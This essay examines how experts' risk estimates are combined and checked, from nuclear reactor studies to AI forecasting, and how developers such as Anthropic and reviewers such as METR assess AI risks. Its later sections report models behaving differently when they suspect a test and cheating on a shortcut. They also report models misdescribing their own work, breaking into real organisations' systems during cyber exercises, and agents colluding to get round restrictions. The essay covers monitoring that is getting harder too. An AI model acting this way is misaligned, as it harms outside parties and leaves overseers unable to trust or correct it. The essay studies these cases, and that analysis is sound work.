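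How analysts combine experts' answers can matter as much as how much weight they give each expert. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. When the analysts instead combined the experts' whole probability distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200 with either kind of weighting.

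### When there may be no experts

All these scores come from questions whose answers can be checked. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also reviewed EPA's particle study, considered when to ask experts in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He thinks their probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence if they know enough to have a basis for prediction. On some topics, nobody knows enough. Colson and Cooke cite his warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. A toxicologist can use data from rats to estimate effects in people, but a biologist has no comparable data for predicting whether some group will try to release a pathogen.

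Morgan also rejects using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. He would use it only when the best available studies leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. Kotra and colleagues wrote a similar rule for Yucca Mountain.

Even experts with relevant knowledge may never learn that their estimates for rare events were wrong. Suppose an engineer lists 100 unrelated accidents and gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year. If she is right, there is a 90% chance that none will happen. If the true chances are ten times higher, there is still a 37% chance. A year without accidents is therefore weak evidence that her estimates are sound, although it may feel like confirmation.

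An expert who scores well on seed questions, for example by giving sensible ranges for next year's fish catch, has shown some skill with uncertainty, but has not shown that she can tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that ten seed questions reveal only large differences between experts, even on ordinary quantities. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that people have more confidence in a safety analysis if it uses experts, if it consults several of them, and if it follows a formal technique. They ask whether each of these justifies the added confidence.

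### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power provides the longest test of such an estimate. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. According to Goossens and Cooke, it was the first study to use expert judgement extensively. The team broke possible accidents into sequences of failures and estimated the probability of each failure. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

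NRC then asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the general method but not of the confidence placed in its results. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In January 1979, the *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed with the review that the original peer review had been inadequate.

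People closer to the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the study's error bars 13 times too small, which supported the Lewis committee's view that the study understated its uncertainty.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has since complained that risk studies assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

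Meltdowns at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 brought the total to three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one in 6,700, three times the rate Rasmussen estimated. But with only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, which includes his estimate. The comparison is also inexact, because the study covered American designs and a tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima.

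American plants have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975. If Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 22%. If the true rate was 12 times lower, the chance was about 2%. The record is therefore evidence against the view that the study was far too pessimistic, but half a century of operation is too short to show whether Rasmussen's figure was accurate. The reviewers' criticism of the study's uncertainty has held up better than any single estimate. The pipe-break panel's estimates are also hard to check, because there were no large breaks to count when they were re-examined after 20 years.

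### Forecasting AI

AI forecasters get quicker feedback on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and described it in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, debated them and tried to change each other's minds.

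By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Four concerned what AI systems would achieve, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Achievement | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
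| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters' predictions were further off. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably get all four forecasts wrong, so the four errors are not independent. The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. In both fields the specialists predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

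Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

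The groups disagreed much more about catastrophe. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whom to believe, but found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk.

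People who want earlier action can argue that the forecasters who saw the least danger also expected AI to improve most slowly, and were wrong about the pace. Those forecasters have good reason to reconsider any low estimate that rested on slow progress. Their error does not show that 3% is right, because the step from a capable system to a catastrophe involves further judgements that nobody has checked. Sceptics can fairly point to the lack of correlation, but that is no reason to prefer 0.38% either.

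The institute's study of biological risk, published in July 2025, contains both kinds of question. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until 2030 or later, but subsequent tests with the non-profit SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

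The forecasters were thus about five years too slow on the part that a test could check. The other part, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, may never be checked. By the 3/*p* formula, ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5% would take about 200 years without such an epidemic, and AI would not stay the same for that long.

### Conditions that favour good judgement

Quick feedback probably improves experts' accuracy most. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are known for good calibration. The benefit may not carry over to other subjects, since the superforecasters had practised on short-term questions and still did worst on AI progress. AI experts could get quick feedback by predicting test results or incidents over the next few months, on questions whose answers would change the estimate of the larger risk.

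Reference data give forecasters a starting point. Simple trend lines did well in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that experts should begin with the trend and explain any departure from it. The specialists who estimated leukaemia survival also did well as a group when they extended a curve from trial data. But a trend can mislead when conditions change, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to extend.

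The case for breaking questions into parts is more modest. Rasmussen's team was right about which failures mattered, though its overall estimate remains unverified. The pipe-break panel agreed on causes but disagreed widely about frequencies. Breaking a question into parts also lets analysts replace a judgement with a measurement when one becomes available, but it can create false confidence if they leave out a sequence of events.

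Independence between experts is harder to get than a large panel. In 40 panels with at least ten members each, Cooke found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the truth fell within their distributions. If *n* experts' errors all have the same correlation *ρ*, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of 11 is worth about 2.2 independent experts, and even a panel of a thousand would be worth less than 2.6. Agreement within a panel is correspondingly weak evidence, and Cooke found that it did not predict accuracy. An agency with money for more opinions would usually learn more from a few people who use different data and methods than from many who have read the same papers.

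## Which AI risks cannot be settled by testing before release?

AI developers can test their products far more cheaply than reactor builders can. They can run thousands of identical copies of a model overnight and keep all the output. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced models in about two years for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But even a huge number of tests settles little if what they measure is only loosely related to the harm, and how closely the two are related varies greatly between AI risks.

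| Risk | What a test before release can measure | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a defined task | The error rate | Whether real users bring harder cases |
| Help with a biological attack | Whether novices do better at harmless laboratory work | Whether anyone attempts an attack and completes the other steps |
| Misconduct in one use out of 100 million | More frequent misconduct | The rare cases |
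| Misuse of real power | Behaviour in a simulation | Behaviour when the stakes are real |
| Many AI systems interacting | Small groups in a closed environment | Combinations that nobody tried |
| Automated AI research | The work of the current model | The models it helps to build |

### Errors that testers can count

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to turn doctors' recordings into written notes. Testers can run the model on a few thousand of the hospital's recordings, compare its notes with notes that people have checked, and count the mistakes. Errors are common enough to show up in a sample of that size, and the test harms no patients.

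Even this sort of evidence is thin for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systematic tests of agents' reliability as limited and lacking common standards. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. For example, a model could give the right dose of a drug in a test and the wrong one six months later, after the official advice has changed. Repeating the test would catch that error, so a regulator should ask for more testing here and has little need for expert panels.

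### Novices in a laboratory

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to attempt a biological attack. Researchers can instead run a proxy test, a safe experiment on part of the danger, to estimate uplift, which is how much having an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm.

From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen before the trial, was how many people completed the whole workflow.

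Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, although chance could explain the difference. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

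So few people finished the workflow that the main result rules out very little. By a standard calculation, the result is consistent with AI having cut the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would have been without AI, or having nearly tripled it. Active Site would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

The trial is still a warning against reading uplift off an exam score. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring most individual expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems, but a few months later novices with access to leading models finished no more often than those without. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make the general point that a model's capabilities are a source of risk and do not measure harm in the world. To get from one to the other, an analyst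 has to estimate each step in between. In a simplified form,

*P*(attack) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(production, given an attempt) × *P*(release, given production).

The trial tests only the middle factor. If AI doubled that factor and did not change the others, the risk would double. But easily available help might also persuade more people to try, and no laboratory trial measures that. The participants were beginners with a few weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker might have training, colleagues and a year to work, but would have to obtain dangerous material undetected. Some of these differences make the trial understate the danger and others make it overstate the danger, and the trial cannot show which matter more.

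The finding of no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025 is also weak evidence about later models. If novices had clearly done better, a regulator could assume that later models would help at least as much, unless developers blocked the help.

### Once in 100 million uses

If a model deleted a company's records and hid the deletion in one use out of 100 million, and people used it a billion times a day, this would happen ten times a day. By the formula for a failure-free record, ruling out that failure rate before release would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Every trial would have to resemble real use, and someone would have to check each one for hidden damage.

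Attackers make the average failure rate less meaningful, because they don't pick their requests at random. A user who finds wording that defeats a safeguard can post it online, and others can then cause the failure whenever they want, even if testers had estimated its rate at one in 100 million.

The model may also become more capable after the tests. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, better tools for reading and editing code. It solved 12.5% of a set of real programming problems, while the same model had solved 1.3% with an earlier method. A 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues found that most improvements of this kind raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in the computing power used for training would have done. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

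A developer whose model scores just below some danger level needs a safety margin, because tools that nobody has invented yet could push the model past that level. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it cannot withdraw them even if the margin turns out to be too small.

### When the model suspects a test

AI models can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests because somebody programmed them to. Some models can already distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the Bengio report.

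In December 2026, AISI published an extreme case from its pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, clean results lose most of their value as evidence. Out of 1,000 such runs without misconduct, only about 40 would show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Forty clean runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only misconduct rates above about 7%.

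In the worst case, a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it. But a model may also consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Or it may suspect tests during ordinary use too, in which case its suspicion would not distinguish the two settings. We cannot tell from the 96% figure alone which of these is true.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for cases where the model's suspicion that it was being tested had some effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how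 much.

A small experiment suggests how to find out whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. In separate tests, Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own code, which led peralice at first to mistake some correct reports of cheating for grading bugs.

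### Tests that reached real computers

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases from exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

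The earliest incident, in January, involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its target unreachable. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. The model then found an outside party's computer and stated that it believed the machine was part of the exercise. It took control using a password from a file there and read one person's personal information. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them (Xinhua, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models*, 2026). Anthropic found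 no evidence of lasting harm in those three cases.

Anthropic had trouble finding the incidents in its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Most of the scanned transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, so the result does not mean that such behaviour occurs about once in 120 million runs.

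AISI had a similar incident, although it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its testers face the problem that Weinberg saw in testing a reactor's safety rods all at once, which is that a realistic test may cause the accident it is meant to study. Sealing off the test reduces that risk but may make the test unrealistic.

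Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's exercise in a simulation to check whether these incidents could be dismissed because the models thought their victims were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blamed its own security, but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that finds poor reasons to think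 it is in a simulation could also find them during ordinary use.

### Real power, many systems and automated research

A model might misuse control of a company's payments only when it could get away with it. It would behave well in a simulation, where it has nothing to gain, and giving it real control to test it would create the danger. Testers can give it small amounts of real authority, but good behaviour with a budget of £100 may not carry over to £100 million. Its behaviour could change even without a hidden plan, because a model may respond differently to situations unlike any in its training or testing.

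Developers can test their own model thoroughly and still know little about how it will behave among others. A hundred kinds of agent can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and their makers may be competitors. In September 2026, researchers calling themselves the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Muncaster, the agents had been doing a web research task and used the site to share answers and get round restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had mentioned collusion and correlated failures among agents as concerns with little empirical evidence so far. The wiki incident is a case of collusion, but one case doesn't show how often it happens.

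When AI systems automate AI research, the harm may come from a model that does not exist yet. A system that behaves in unintended ways while helping with safety research could make later models less safe, possibly in ways that are hard to detect. AISI simulates this kind of work to see whether models sabotage it, and has tested four Claude models, two of them before release. These tests can expose a tendency to sabotage in the tested model, but they cannot show what its successors will do or how quickly they will arrive.

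Testing just before release is also too late for this risk, because a company can use a model for research long before selling it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### Untestable, or only untested?

Calling a risk untestable can excuse a company from an expensive experiment, or let a critic hold on to a fear that no result could refute. People who want more evidence before regulators act can point out that some of these gaps in evidence began to narrow as soon as somebody tried to test the risk. AISI needed only 43 runs to observe Mythos 5 acting against real people and organisations, because the model did so in about a fifth of them. peralice took two days to measure the effect of one sentence about testing. A larger uplift trial, with trained biologists as well as novices, would need money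 and volunteers but no new method.

Developers may be able to estimate the risk of rare behaviour without running hundreds of millions of trials. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each of a limited set of requests, even when that probability was far too small for the answer to appear in an ordinary test. They then used the statistics of extreme values to predict the highest such probability in a larger set of requests, and their forecasts worked for sets up to about a thousand times larger. At that ratio, a developer could use a million tests to forecast the risk across a billion uses, provided that users' requests resemble the tested ones. The method is harder to apply to an agent that does harm through a long series of individually harmless steps.

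Developers can learn more by staged access, in which they open a model to a small group, watch what happens and then admit more users. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. How much protection this gives depends on the harm. Suppose *n* uses pass without a serious failure and the next stage has ten times as many uses. By the 3/*n* formula, the expected number of failures in that stage could be as high as

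10*n* × 3/*n* = 30.

A regulator might accept 30 cases of bad tax advice in order to learn the true rate, but it could not accept even one release of a dangerous pathogen for that purpose. The first users may also be unrepresentative, since a vetted group of companies contains few criminals.

Staged access works only if somebody notices the failures. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Better monitoring may therefore help a regulator more than another round of tests before release.

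Incident reports would help for a similar reason, although OpenAI concedes that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by their models. A regulator could use such reports much as nuclear engineers use records of cracks and leaks in pipes. If companies also reported how many runs had given a model the opportunity to misbehave, the regulator could see whether break-ins or attempts to evade monitoring were becoming more common. It would still have to judge how likely one of these is to lead to a catastrophe, just as the pipe-break panel had to judge how often a crack becomes a break.

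## What evidence do AI developers offer, and what do laws ask for?

Governments learn about most AI risks from the companies that build the models. The larger developers publish a safety framework, which sets out in advance which capabilities would call for stronger precautions. They also publish a system card with test results for each new model. In 2026 Anthropic added risk reports, which cover its models over several months and give a conclusion about the risk of each kind of catastrophe. The second report, published in August, was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

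### What goes into a verdict

Capability tests come closest to measurement. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the model performed as well as it could. But recent models get nearly perfect scores on many tests, and a perfect score shows only that the tasks were too easy to find the model's limits. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself had become too easy in this way.

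Companies test their safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic pays outsiders a "bug bounty" for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. It has also built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared this system with the bounties it ran between April and September, and met its goal of having the system match or exceed all the bounty hunters together.

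That comparison shows which search was better, but a regulator would also want to know how many jailbreaks both searches missed. The overlap between them allows a rough estimate. Suppose the automated system finds 40 jailbreaks and the bounty hunters find 30, with 20 in common. The hunters found half of the system's 40, so if the searches were independent, the hunters' 30 are probably about half of all jailbreaks. The total would then be about 60, and since the two searches found 50 between them, about 10 would remain undiscovered. The true number could be much higher, because a jailbreak that is hard for one search to find is probably hard for the other.

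Other evidence is indirect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions. Companies also answer questions from evaluators. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading.

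Companies judge this evidence against thresholds they wrote themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three developers' wording. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic had dropped its category for cyberattacks without ever setting a threshold. Companies often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes the decision hard for anyone else to check.

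### Sixteen employees and a "very low" risk

In its February report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lets readers trace the reasons for that conclusion.

Since most of the tests had become too easy, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and decided that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five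 had never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

All 15 people therefore chose the lowest answer on the form, some of them after a conversation: that the replacement was less than 50% likely. An employee who put the probability at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so the survey could not distinguish a very low probability from a fairly high one, even if every answer was sincere and well calibrated.

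The rest of Anthropic's argument was judgement. Anthropic took its employees' opinions as a sign of what the model could do. It treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument for it. Anthropic also assumed that a model unable to automate research fully posed little risk. METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

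The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. The title named the danger level in question, the first line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the key table was about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it would not have contacted an employee who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%.

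METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan cited this trial as a reason to disbelieve an earlier Anthropic survey, in which heavy users reported a median doubling of their output. The trial suggests that people overstate how much AI helps them, whereas the wording of the February survey would have led respondents to understate what the model could do. A regulator therefore cannot correct staff surveys by applying the same adjustment to all of them.

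METR eventually agreed with the "very low" verdict, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence (METR, 2026). It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. The record of public use is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

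### Adding up "unlikely"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a longer chain of reasoning about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to its table of contents, the report argues for eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be affecting a model's behaviour generally without anyone having noticed. The report supports this claim with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current models are each used to argue that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained the current models are each used to argue that it is "somewhat unlikely".

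How far four such arguments add up depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each argument alone would reduce the probability of hidden misalignment to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply to

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256,

a probability of about 0.4%. If all four depend on the same assumption, for example that a misaligned model would have given itself away by now, the probability stays near 20%. Tests supply some of the material for each argument, but the step from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely" is a judgement about overlap. Another of the eight claims, that Anthropic has considered enough ways in which things could go wrong, is beyond any test.

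Between February and August, Anthropic raised its verdict on misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters had been inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Testing how well a filter works is of little use if nobody checks that it is switched on. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but readers in February had no way to discover it.

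METR also reviewed the misalignment argument, but only in the internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, readers who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company has vetoed a harsher one.

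### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got far more access for its next review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

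*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. The company reaches this threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if it "observes or expects" a doubled pace, with two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to produce still more acceleration.

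In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its researchers considerably faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

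METR published its own findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

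METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, and called this substantially uncertain. The guess matters because the answer depends on the baseline. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual pace is then only

2/1.2 ≈ 1.7

times what it would have been without AI. According to Zinner, the policy uses both kinds of comparison, one with expected progress without much help from AI and one with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed. The same data can therefore show a doubling against one baseline and not against the other.

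Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

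People who had seen more of the evidence also disagreed about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' later assessment and thought the threshold had been crossed by then.

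Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On 26 October it warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had now decided that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

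These statements are compatible, since the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's expectations. But the prospectus does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

### What the episode shows

METR's review was useful because it gave the public a less reassuring account of the August figures than Anthropic had. METR had also negotiated the right to disclose redactions, so readers at least know that the published evidence is not the main basis for its conclusions. Its earlier reviews had been subject to a veto. But METR still needed Anthropic's agreement for access, and it could not show others the evidence that had persuaded it.

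Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing ways to speed it up would add to it. That justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. The NRC reads reactor designers' trade secrets and withholds them from the public, but no American agency has similar routine access to AI companies. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material.

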